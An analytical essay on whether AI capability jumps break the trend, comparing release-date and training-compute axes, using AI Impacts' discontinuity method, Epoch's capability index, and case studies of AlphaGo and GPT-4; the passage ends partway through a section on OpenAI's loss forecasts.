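# Calendar time versus compute in judging whether an AI capability jump breaks the trend

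## What counts as a jump, and what the horizontal axis changes

Researchers track AI progress by testing each new model on a set of tasks and plotting its score alongside those of earlier models. The points usually fall near a line. Occasionally a model lands well above it, and commentators say that AI has made a jump or broken its trend. Forecasters, governments and AI companies care about such jumps because they could mean that there will be less warning before a dangerous ability appears, or that AI has started to speed up its own development.

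The vertical axis of such a chart shows the score. The horizontal axis usually shows the release date, which gives the calendar trend, but it can instead show training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the developer used to train the model. The same model can be far above the trend line on one chart and right on it on the other, so anyone who says a model broke the trend has to specify which trend they mean. If a company uses many times its usual compute on one release, the score may look years early by date even though it matches the compute trend. If a company finds a better training method and uses no extra compute, the score may be on the calendar trend but well above the compute trend.

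### Years of progress at the old rate

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden leaps in older technologies, gives a usable definition of a jump. Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, who extended the study until 2020, define a discontinuity as "abrupt progress far above what one would have expected by extrapolation" and measure its size by how many years early the progress came.

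The calculation is short. In the example that AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives, the record on some measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. The old trend predicted 610, so the residual, the gap between the result and the prediction, is 190 units. At 2 units a year, 190 units would have taken 95 years, and the invention is a 95-year discontinuity. In general:

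discontinuity in years = (result − trend's prediction) ÷ earlier yearly rate

The prediction keeps rising even when a field makes no progress, so if a field stands still for a century and then makes up exactly the century's expected progress in one step, AI Impacts counts no discontinuity. This matters for AI because a developer may go a long time between large models.

Most of the judgement goes into deciding what the earlier trend was. AI Impacts assumed a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly had some other shape, and took the average rate between the first and last points of the relevant stretch instead of fitting a line through all of them. The researchers kept the expected rate after one surprising result, but started a new, faster trend after two in a row. They called a discontinuity moderate if it was at least 10 years and large if it was at least 100. They also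 called it "robust" only if one of them judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

They asked for suggestions of technologies, and offered a bounty, rather than sampling at random. They collected about ninety suggestions, then looked for measures on which each invention might plausibly have made a difference and for which records existed. For the cotton gin, that could mean cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth of cotton, or the number of injuries to workers. They threw out measures that someone could have contrived to contain a jump. Because they were looking for discontinuities, their counts are something like an upper bound on how common these are in technology generally.

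Of 38 trends in about 21 areas, 20 contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. The researchers found 88 such discontinuities, 39 of them larger than a century, but only ten events produced a large one that they also judged robust. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. Neither of the AI trends in the collection had a ten-year jump. AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose 2012 competition win drew the field towards deep learning, fell short, though this is weak evidence because the prior trend was only two years long. Every chess program between 1984 and 2018 also fell short.

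The results depended heavily on what the researchers put on the vertical axis. Nuclear weapons made an enormous leap in explosive power per kilogram but no clear leap per dollar, although AI Impacts calls its evidence on cost weak. Across the collection, single product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, while measures closer to a product's purpose averaged 0.3. One plausible reason is that a determined builder can push a single feature far by spending more money or sacrificing other features. The steamship Great Eastern looks like a case of this, though how early it came depends on which trend the researchers assume. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of warships. A hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising, also fits the warship data, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of it.

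### What goes into a model

AI Impacts measured all of this against the calendar. For AI, training compute is an obvious alternative, because developers decide how much of it to buy and outsiders can often estimate the amount. Using such estimates for 2010 to May 2024, the research group Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. For models among the ten largest at their release, it grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period and 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Epoch recommends summarizing the growth as 4- to 5-fold a year, and the November 2026 version of its *Trends in AI* gives 5-fold a year for frontier language models since 2020.

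These averages come from scattered points, so a few outliers can change them. Epoch left out two versions of the Go program AlphaGo, which had used extraordinary amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers the recent growth rate for the largest models from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold. The scatter is also why the choice of axis matters. If every developer raised compute by the same factor each year, a chart against the date and a chart against the logarithm of compute would differ only in their axis labels.

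A finished model also uses compute when it answers a question. This is called inference compute, or test-time compute, and users can often choose how much of it to allow. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 136.2 on Epoch AI's general capability scale without extended thinking, 138.3 with a budget of about 16,000 tokens (word fragments) for thinking before it answered, and 139.2 with 64,000. On a mock version of an American school mathematics competition, its score rose from 22% to 58%. These results share one release date and one training run, so they line up vertically whether the horizontal axis shows release date or training compute. Comparisons between models therefore have to hold inference compute fixed, or at least state it.

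Algorithmic progress, through better methods or data, lowers the compute a developer needs for a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this with a line of capability against training compute. An innovation, such as a better way of filtering the training data, moves the whole line to the left by some factor, because each level of capability now takes less compute. Multiplying a model's actual training compute by that factor gives its effective compute, the amount the old method would have needed to do as well. If today's methods are five times as efficient as those of 2020, a training run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2020 terms.

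### The same gain on two axes

A one-line model is enough to show how the axes come apart:

S = a + b·log10(E·C)

Here S is the score, C is training compute and E is efficiency relative to some reference year, so E·C is effective compute. The constant b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds to the score, and a sets where the scale starts. Inference compute stays constant. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fit an equation of this form to real models, except that they use natural logarithms and include efficiency in the constant term.

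The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the score splits into a part from compute and a part from efficiency:

S = a + b·log10(C) + b·log10(E)

Let compute grow by gC orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude being a factor of ten), and efficiency by gE. Each year then adds b·gC points from compute and b·gE points from efficiency, and the calendar trend rises by

b(gC + gE)

points a year. A chart against the date displays only this sum. A field that gets all its progress from bigger budgets and a field that gets all of it from better ideas can have identical calendar trends.

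Suppose b is 10, efficiency doesn't change, and compute normally grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of Epoch's range. The logarithm of 4.5 is 0.65, so the trend rises by 6.5 points a year. A developer then releases a model one year after its last one, using 68 times as much compute. The logarithm of 68 is 1.83, so the score rises by 18.3 points. The trend over time predicted a rise of 6.5 points, which leaves a residual of 11.8 points, or 1.8 years of progress at the earlier rate. When the trend is plotted against compute, the residual is zero, because the score could have been predicted from the curve and the size of the training run.

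In the reverse case, compute stays fixed for a year while efficiency rises 4.5-fold. The score rises by 6.5 points, as it does every year, so the calendar chart shows no jump. On the compute chart, the new model is 6.5 points directly above its predecessor.

| What changed in one year | Gain in S | Against the date | Against training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ×4.5 | 6.5 points | on trend | on trend |
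| Compute ×68 | 18.3 points | 11.8 points above (1.8 years ahead) | on trend |
| Efficiency ×4.5 | 6.5 points | on trend | 6.5 points above |

A factor of 68 is large but plausible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and GPT-4 with 2 × 10^25, 67 times as much. The releases were 2.8 years apart, and growth of 4.5-fold a year over that period gives almost exactly that factor. In the example, the same increase happens in one year.

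The constant b turns out not to matter for the size of the discontinuity in years. It multiplies both the residual and the yearly rate, so it cancels, and what remains is

years ahead = (orders of magnitude of compute beyond the trend) ÷ (gC + gE)

In the example, the surplus is 1.83 − 0.65 = 1.18 orders of magnitude, and dividing by 0.65 gives the 1.8 years. This calculation holds efficiency constant, but efficiency also rises. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for gE is about 0.8, with a very wide range around it. If efficiency rises at that usual pace in the year in question, the denominator becomes 0.65 + 0.8 = 1.45, and the same oversized training run is only about 0.8 years ahead. A given surplus of compute equals fewer years when the field moves faster, so "years ahead" is a poor unit for comparing jumps from periods with different rates of progress.

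### Moving along the curve and shifting it

The large training run in the table uses the same method with more compute, so its higher score is a movement along the existing curve. The better method shifts the curve up, since it raises the score at any given amount of compute.

Families of models that a developer trains in several sizes with one recipe give clean examples of movement along a curve. Meta released the smallest and largest versions of its language model Llama 2 on the same date in July 2023. Epoch AI scores them at 98.4 and 113.6 on its capability scale, a difference of about 15 points. The largest has ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and was trained on the same data, so it took roughly ten times the compute.

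Ho and colleagues rely on such families because compute and methods have improved together over the history of AI, so a fit across all models cannot easily separate their effects on scores. Within a family the method is constant, and the slope reflects compute alone. Their average slope over three Llama families, converted roughly to Epoch's present scale, is about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The slope for Llama 2 in Epoch's current scores is 15 points. These figures show only that the b of 10 in the worked example is a realistic size.

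When the curve shifts upward, a given capability takes less compute, measured along the horizontal axis, and a given amount of compute yields more capability, measured along the vertical axis. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* calls the first the access effect, because more developers can reach a given level, and the second the performance effect, because each developer can reach a higher one. Both come from the same change in E. In the example, that change gives a 4.5-fold saving in compute or a 6.5-point gain, depending on how the developer uses it.

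The simple formula treats E and C as independent, which is not quite right. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports tests of several innovations in small language models. The innovations it classes as compute-independent gave a combined gain worth up to 3.5 times the compute. Those it classes as compute-dependent made the smallest models worse than the baseline, and the gap closed only as the models grew. Such an innovation changes the curve's slope as well as shifting it. Ho and colleagues allow for this possibility but lacked the data to test it. So when a developer scales up a great deal and gets more than the curve predicted, the excess may come from a method that everyone already had but that starts to help only at the new size.

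Effective compute, E·C, counts both levers, and all three rows of the table fall exactly on the line when it is the horizontal axis. However, researchers usually infer a model's efficiency, E, from how far its score exceeds what its training compute would predict, so any surprise in the score raises E and disappears from the chart. Effective compute can reveal a jump only if somebody has estimated E another way, for instance by retraining small models with and without the new method.

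### The vertical scale

A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) is informative only for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. Epoch AI points out that models now pass through the useful middle range so quickly that no one benchmark can show a long trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

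It works rather like a chess rating. Each model gets one number for its capability, S. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which controls how sharply scores on it rise as models improve. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(S − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and models far below or above that level should score close to 0% or 100%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the published results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if enough other models link their tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

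According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI fits the index using only benchmark results and assumes nothing about release dates or compute. This makes the index suitable for studying trends against either one, because assuming that later or larger models are better would have built part of any such trend into the scores. The roughly straight line that Ho and colleagues find in frontier scores over time therefore reflects the models, or at least the models and the benchmarks together.

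But the same jump on the ECI can produce gains of quite different sizes on the underlying tests. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with the ARC-AGI puzzles, which have the same estimated difficulty. A model that goes from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A newspaper that reported only the ARC-AGI result would make the same improvement look more dramatic.

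Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a ten-point difference should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. But the spacing between models depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. A different S-shaped curve could rank the models almost identically while widening some gaps and narrowing others, so the order of the models is more reliable than the relative size of the gaps between them.

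Other measures are designed to stretch the scale. The evaluation group METR reports a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of this horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 150 on the ECI, and Opus 4.6 scores 155. By that conversion, the gain can be described as five points or as roughly a doubling of the time horizon, and the second sounds much bigger.

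As with the Great Eastern, stating the jump in years of progress helps only if the extrapolation suits the scale. Suppose the horizon doubles every five months and has just gone from 100 to 200 minutes. A straight line through those values predicts 300 minutes five months later, but the actual figure is 400. At the earlier rate of 20 minutes a month, the 100-minute residual puts the model five months ahead. The same thing happens at each later doubling, so this method finds a new discontinuity every five months in a trend that has not changed. On a logarithmic scale, the trend is a straight line and there are no discontinuities.

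A single number also hides differences between abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability implied, and worse on one that involved images. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four scales instead of one, including scientific knowledge and "agentic" ability, which is the ability to carry out work over many steps. A model that improved sharply on one of these scales but not on the others would show only a modest gain on the ECI.

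AI Impacts' unit, years of progress, also works on the ECI scale, but its thresholds are too large. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and that models without such training improve by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would be 140 points, whereas the gap between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is 36. For AI, the interesting leads are a matter of months, and the index's imprecision starts to matter at that scale. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about three points to either side of its score, or nearly three months of progress at the recent rate. Refitting the index on new data also changes old scores. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in one of Epoch's datasets and about 147 in a later one.

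## AlphaGo, 2015 to 2017: playing strength adjusted for hardware

In October 2015, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 at the board game Go. No program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap before. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that people had thought this was at least a decade away.

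*Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes AI Impacts' list of research projects, which names Go as a possible jump in Elo rating "adjusted for hardware". The group's finished cases include chess but not Go, so they don't give the size of the Go jump in years. Go was also used as evidence in the dispute between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether AI will advance smoothly or in leaps.

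An Elo rating is a number computed from game results, such that the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

A lead of 230 points means winning 79% of games, and corresponds to roughly one amateur rank.

The hardware adjustment was necessary because Go programs choose moves by searching through possible continuations, and the same program searches further on a bigger computer. Small teams had written most of the earlier programs, while DeepMind had Google's machines. A leap in Elo might therefore have fit the existing relationship between hardware and playing strength, with DeepMind being the first developer willing to pay for that much hardware. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so hardware accounted for half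 to two thirds of the total.

### One machine against the cluster

The strongest programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. They simulated many games from the current position to judge each move, and ran more simulations for the moves that looked promising. AlphaGo kept this search and added two neural networks. A policy network proposed plausible moves, so the search had fewer to consider, and a value network estimated the winner from the position alone. Both networks ran on graphics chips (GPUs), which the older programs did not use.

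DeepMind ran a tournament in which the main programs had five seconds per move. Because the time was fixed, the hardware each program used is a rough measure of its inference compute.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen | 8 | none | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | none | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |

The distributed version led Crazy Stone, the best of the earlier programs, by 1,211 points. The single-machine version led it by 961, so about four fifths of the lead remains without the cluster. The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and it won 77% of games against Crazy Stone when Crazy Stone was given four free moves at the start.

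Extra hardware improved AlphaGo surprisingly little at this level. Moving from one machine to a cluster with 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs added 250 points. A still larger cluster, with 280 GPUs, added another 28. At the first rate, about 190 points for each tenfold increase in hardware, a 961-point lead would take about 100,000 times as much hardware. Crazy Stone might have gained more from a cluster than AlphaGo did, but nobody in the tournament tried it.

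The single-machine comparison was not quite fair either, because AlphaGo had eight GPUs. Silver and colleagues also tested it with fewer, at two seconds a move. With two GPUs it rated 2,738, still 809 points above Crazy Stone, but with one it rated 2,181, which reduced the lead to 252. However, DeepMind had given each rival program the best hardware configuration it supported. Crazy Stone could not use GPUs, so adding them would not have helped it catch up. AlphaGo was new partly because its method could use GPUs to play better.

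Tests with parts of the program removed give cleaner evidence. With both networks switched off, AlphaGo rated 1,457 on its 48 CPUs, well below Crazy Stone on 32, so the rest of its search was not exceptional. Playing without any search, a version of the policy network that DeepMind had improved through self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi, a good amateur-level program that simulated 100,000 games for every move. The best previous network of this kind had won 11%. A bigger computer during play cannot explain this large gain, because the network used very little compute to choose its moves.

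The cluster mattered more for beating Fan Hui than for leading other programs. Given his rating of 2,908, the single machine would have had slightly less than an even chance of beating him in each game, and the distributed version about a 79% chance. The comparison is rough because only ten games connect his rating to those of the programs, but it suggests that the date when a computer first beat a professional depended partly on how much hardware DeepMind used.

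Ratings from the same tournament give a crude estimate of how many years early AlphaGo was. GnuGo, which relied on the search methods in use before 2006, rated 431. Crazy Stone rated about 1,500 points higher in 2015, a gain of some 165 points a year over nine years. At that rate, AlphaGo's lead equaled nearly six years of progress when it ran on one machine and a little over seven when it ran on the cluster, both below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

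However, GnuGo ran on a single CPU and Crazy Stone on 32, so some of the earlier progress came from hardware. If hardware supplied half to two thirds of it, as in Grace's six areas, better methods had been adding only 55 to 83 points a year, and AlphaGo's one-machine lead becomes 12 to 17 years of progress. Adjusting for hardware reduces AlphaGo's lead but slows the earlier trend proportionally more, so the jump is larger when measured in years. I would not rely on the exact figures, because they are based on only two programs and a ratio taken from Grace.

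The tournament results also exclude some late progress. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, which reportedly also used neural networks, briefly reached one rank above Crazy Stone's best on a popular Go server. Counting that result would reduce AlphaGo's one-machine lead from about four ranks to three. Not everyone had expected superhuman play to take another decade. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years.

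### AlphaGo Zero and the two kinds of gain

DeepMind kept improving the program for two more years. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) compared four versions, again at five seconds a move. AlphaGo Fan is the distributed version from 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

| Version | Playing hardware | Elo |
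|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, was rated 2,041 Elo points above the version that had beaten Fan Hui two years earlier. At the previous rate of progress, the gain over those two years would have been about 330 points.

TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks, so TPU counts can't be compared with GPU counts. Rated power is a better way to compare the hardware. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, put it at over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan, roughly 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee and far less for the last two versions. They credit the savings to better hardware at first and to better algorithms later. From AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero, the number of TPUs fell twelvefold while the Elo rating rose by 1,446 points.

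This is a very large shift in the curve of playing strength against playing hardware. But DeepMind had also used far more compute to train the new program. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model.

AlphaGo Zero's training method explains how using compute in training could reduce the compute needed during play. The program started from random moves and learned only from games against itself. At each position, a tree search guided by the network found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to imitate the search's choice and to predict the winner, and repeated the process with the improved network. In each round, the network learned to choose some of the moves that it had previously needed search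 to find. By the end of training, the network without any search was rated 3,055, only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which ran on 176 GPUs.

One DeepMind experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the better method. DeepMind trained four networks on the same set of games and gave each the same search and thinking time. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual network, whose shortcut connections make deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo. Merging the policy and value networks into one added around another 600. These gains are a shift of the curve at fixed data and thinking time. However, training compute may have differed across the four designs, and the games came from three days of AlphaGo Zero's self-play, so all four networks benefited from compute that AlphaGo Lee never had.

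The two AlphaGo Zero runs show movement along the curve. A three-day run produced 4.9 million games and a program that beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The 40-day run that produced the version in the table used 29 million games and a network with twice as many blocks of layers. If the other settings stayed the same, the longer run used about twelve times as much compute. It was needed to overtake AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design but started from human games.

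### An exchange rate from Hex

To work out how much of AlphaGo Zero's reduction in playing compute came from its training, we need to know how much training compute can replace compute used during play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Hex has very simple rules, and researchers can make it harder by enlarging the board.

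Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by having those for the same board size play 1,024 games against each other. Jones set the top of the rating scale at zero, the rating of an existing program that plays perfectly on these small boards. Training took about 500 GPU-hours in total, far less than DeepMind's projects used.

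For each board size, Jones took the best rating reached at each amount of training compute. Ratings are flat while the networks play at random, then rise linearly with the logarithm of compute until they level off at perfect play. On every board size, the rise is about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two games in three. Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the curves for larger boards well.

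The curves contained no spikes. Jones had wondered whether they would, because a spike might have meant that a network had suddenly discovered some key insight. Elo ratings can mislead when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so Jones also rated every snapshot against one top player. The results were noisier and the slope was about 600, but the shape was the same.

To measure the exchange rate between training compute and compute during play, Jones took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied only the size of their search during play, from 1 position to 512. **Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed during play to about a fifteenth for the same strength**, until the search had shrunk to a single position. This surprised Jones, who had expected a given gain in strength to take much less extra compute during play than in training. Jones's explanation is that a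 search during play has to solve only the position on the board, whereas training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might meet.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a curve to some of Jones's results for search during play and accurately predicted the rest. So at least in Hex, strength varies smoothly with inference compute as well as training compute.

If the Hex figures held for Go, AlphaGo Zero's twelvefold saving in TPUs would require about eight times as much training compute, and DeepMind used at least that much more. The smaller playing hardware therefore doesn't prove that the method was better. The extra 1,446 Elo are harder to explain by training compute alone. At 500 points for each factor of ten, they would require almost a thousand times as much, and the whole improvement over AlphaGo Lee, including the hardware saving, would require several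 thousand times as much. DeepMind's paper reports that AlphaGo Lee was trained over several months, but not how much compute this took. A ratio in the thousands seems unlikely to me, and the experiment with four networks also suggests a real shift.

However, applying the Hex results to Go is a guess. Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in two other small board games, Connect Four and Pentago, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts. But in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), they place AlphaGo Zero well below the best curve predicted from those games. If their law holds for Go, DeepMind could have trained a stronger program in the same time by using a network up to a hundred times larger, though each move would then have taken more compute. They warn that Go may scale differently.

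Later work showed that DeepMind's training was far from efficient. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, the open-source program KataGo matched a Facebook replication of AlphaZero with about a fiftieth of the computation. In a 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind researcher who has rebuilt AlphaGo, estimates that building a strong Go program costs a few thousand dollars in rented compute.

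### No earlier trend in training compute

Much of the 2015 jump remains after adjusting for playing hardware, but the published figures do not allow an adjustment for training compute. Training AlphaGo's networks on 50 GPUs took about three weeks for learning from human games, one day for the policy network's self-play and one week for the value network. That is about 1,450 GPU-days, excluding the computation that generated the 30 million games used to train the value network. Earlier programs also learned from expert games, but DeepMind's tournament results list only the hardware they played on.

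A sceptic can therefore argue that AlphaGo's lead came from extra compute during training instead of during play. I think this is partly right, but the older programs relied on shallow models that mostly added up simple features of the position, and these probably could not have benefited from nearly as much training. We have no training compute figures for those programs, so we can't plot an earlier trend in Go strength against training compute to compare AlphaGo with.

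## GPT-4: a jump from the models before it, predicted from smaller runs

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the GPT-3.5 models behind ChatGPT. On a simulated American bar exam, GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth of human candidates, while GPT-4 scored in the top tenth. But OpenAI had forecast part of GPT-4's performance before training finished, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Unlike the Go programs of 2015, GPT-4 had predecessors whose training compute outsiders can estimate, so it can be compared with them by both calendar time and compute.

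### Four baselines for one training run

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware and training compute, for reasons of competition and safety. Epoch AI therefore estimated the compute from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch's database, lists 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. These two figures are compatible, since an A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of the maximum, which means the cluster would have needed 62 to 104 days.

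Training compute is easier to estimate for Google's PaLM, the largest language model of 2022 with a solid estimate, because Google published its size and the amount of training text. The usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token, applied to 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch's figure for GPT-3.5 is almost the same, 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but it is much less certain because that model's parameter count is in doubt.

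The table below compares GPT-4 with these two models, with GPT-3, and with Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia. The compute figures come from Epoch AI. The last column shows how long training compute takes to grow by the given factor at the usual pace of about 4.5-fold a year.

| Earlier model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-4 used | Years between releases | Years needed at the usual pace |
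|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 68 times as much | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 24 times | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| PaLM, April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 times | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 8 times | 0.3 | 1.4 |

GPT-4's compute was exactly on schedule when measured from GPT-3, about half a year early when measured from PaLM, and more than a year early when measured from GPT-3.5.

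The answers differ because the compute of the largest language models grew only about 3.1-fold a year from GPT-3 to PaLM. At the usual pace, a model would have reached 5 × 10^24 FLOP by April 2022. PaLM used half that, and GPT-4 made up the shortfall. AI Impacts would not count this as a discontinuity, because under its method the expected level keeps rising while a field lags behind. But a forecaster who had looked only at the models of 2020 to 2022 would have extrapolated the slower rate, at which an eightfold increase takes 1.9 years, and would have expected a model with GPT-4's compute almost a year later than it came.

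The GPT-3.5 row is the least informative of the four, because release dates are a poor guide to when OpenAI trained each model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before the release date that Epoch lists for GPT-3.5. The 0.3-year gap mostly reflects how long OpenAI waited to release each model after training it.

The GPT-3 row is also partly circular, because Epoch AI fitted the usual pace to models released up to May 2024, including GPT-4. Epoch AI also repeated the exercise using only models up to GPT-3. Training compute had then been growing 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023. GPT-4 falls within that range, but so would a model with half its compute or three times as much.

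The estimate of GPT-4's training compute has a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Compared with GPT-3, that implies growth of between 3.2- and 5.9-fold a year, and neither rate would be remarkable. The uncertainty matters more in the comparison with PaLM, where it determines whether GPT-4 was ahead of or behind the usual pace. GPT-4 was about two months behind at the bottom of the interval and a year ahead at the top.

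Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" entry, a label that allows for an error of up to a factor of 31 in either direction. But the label applies to whichever of the three recorded quantities (compute, parameters and dataset size) is most uncertain, so the narrower interval is the better one to use for compute.

### The step by date

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.2 on the ECI (90% interval 120.8 to 130.1), 13 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scores 113.0 (105.1 to 117.6). The intervals do not overlap.

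Epoch AI finds a gain of 6 points a year for models without reasoning training from GPT-4 onwards. At that rate, 13 points is 2.2 years of progress. The estimate ranges from half a year, using the nearest ends of the two intervals, to four years, using the furthest ends.

The rate should come from the years before GPT-4, but the current index has no models from before 2023. If progress was faster before GPT-4 than after it, the lead was shorter. At 14 points a year, the pace of the later reasoning models, the lead would be less than one year.

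The size of the jump also depends on which versions are compared. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.9, only 9 points above the GPT-3.5 Turbo of the same month. Later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo score 118 (November 2023) and 114 (January 2024). Some of that movement is probably noise in the index, since the intervals on all these scores are wide.

How long GPT-4's record stood is another measure of its lead. The next model to beat it on the index was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, which scored 126.5. That was only 0.3 points higher after eleven and a half months, when the trend of 6 points a year would have added nearly 6. Plotted against time, then, GPT-4 looks like a jump followed by a flat stretch. GPT-4 is 3 points above Epoch's fitted line, or half a year ahead, and Claude 3 Opus is nearly 3 points below it. The line understates GPT-4's lead because GPT-4 is the first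 point in the fit and pulls the line upwards.

The flat stretch may be partly due to missing data. The dataset has no score for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023 and which Epoch estimates used more than twice GPT-4's training compute. If Gemini would have scored higher than GPT-4, then GPT-4 held the record for nine months instead of nearly twelve.

OpenAI's own comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 is less uniform than the bar exam suggests.

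| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, out of 400 | 213 | 298 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval, short programming problems | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Hard Leetcode programming problems, out of 45 | 0 | 3 |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing, out of 6 | 4 | 4 |
| AMC 10 school mathematics competition, out of 150 | 36 | 30 |

The bar exam score rose from 213 to 298, which was enough to go from the bottom tenth to the top tenth because so many human candidates score in that range. GPT-4 did no better than its predecessor on a writing test, and slightly worse on one of the mathematics competitions.

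The choice of baseline also changes the verdict when the jump is judged by calendar time. On METR's time horizon, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by a factor of 36 over 2.8 years. That is a doubling about every six and a half months, which Epoch AI describes as consistent with the longer-term trend. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 instead gives a lead of perhaps two years.

### What OpenAI forecast, and what it could not

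OpenAI could not afford to tune a run of this size by trial and error, so it built training methods that behaved predictably as models grew. Its first forecast concerned the loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token of a text. OpenAI trained small models with GPT-4's methods, using up to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted this curve to their final losses:

L(C) = a·C^b + c

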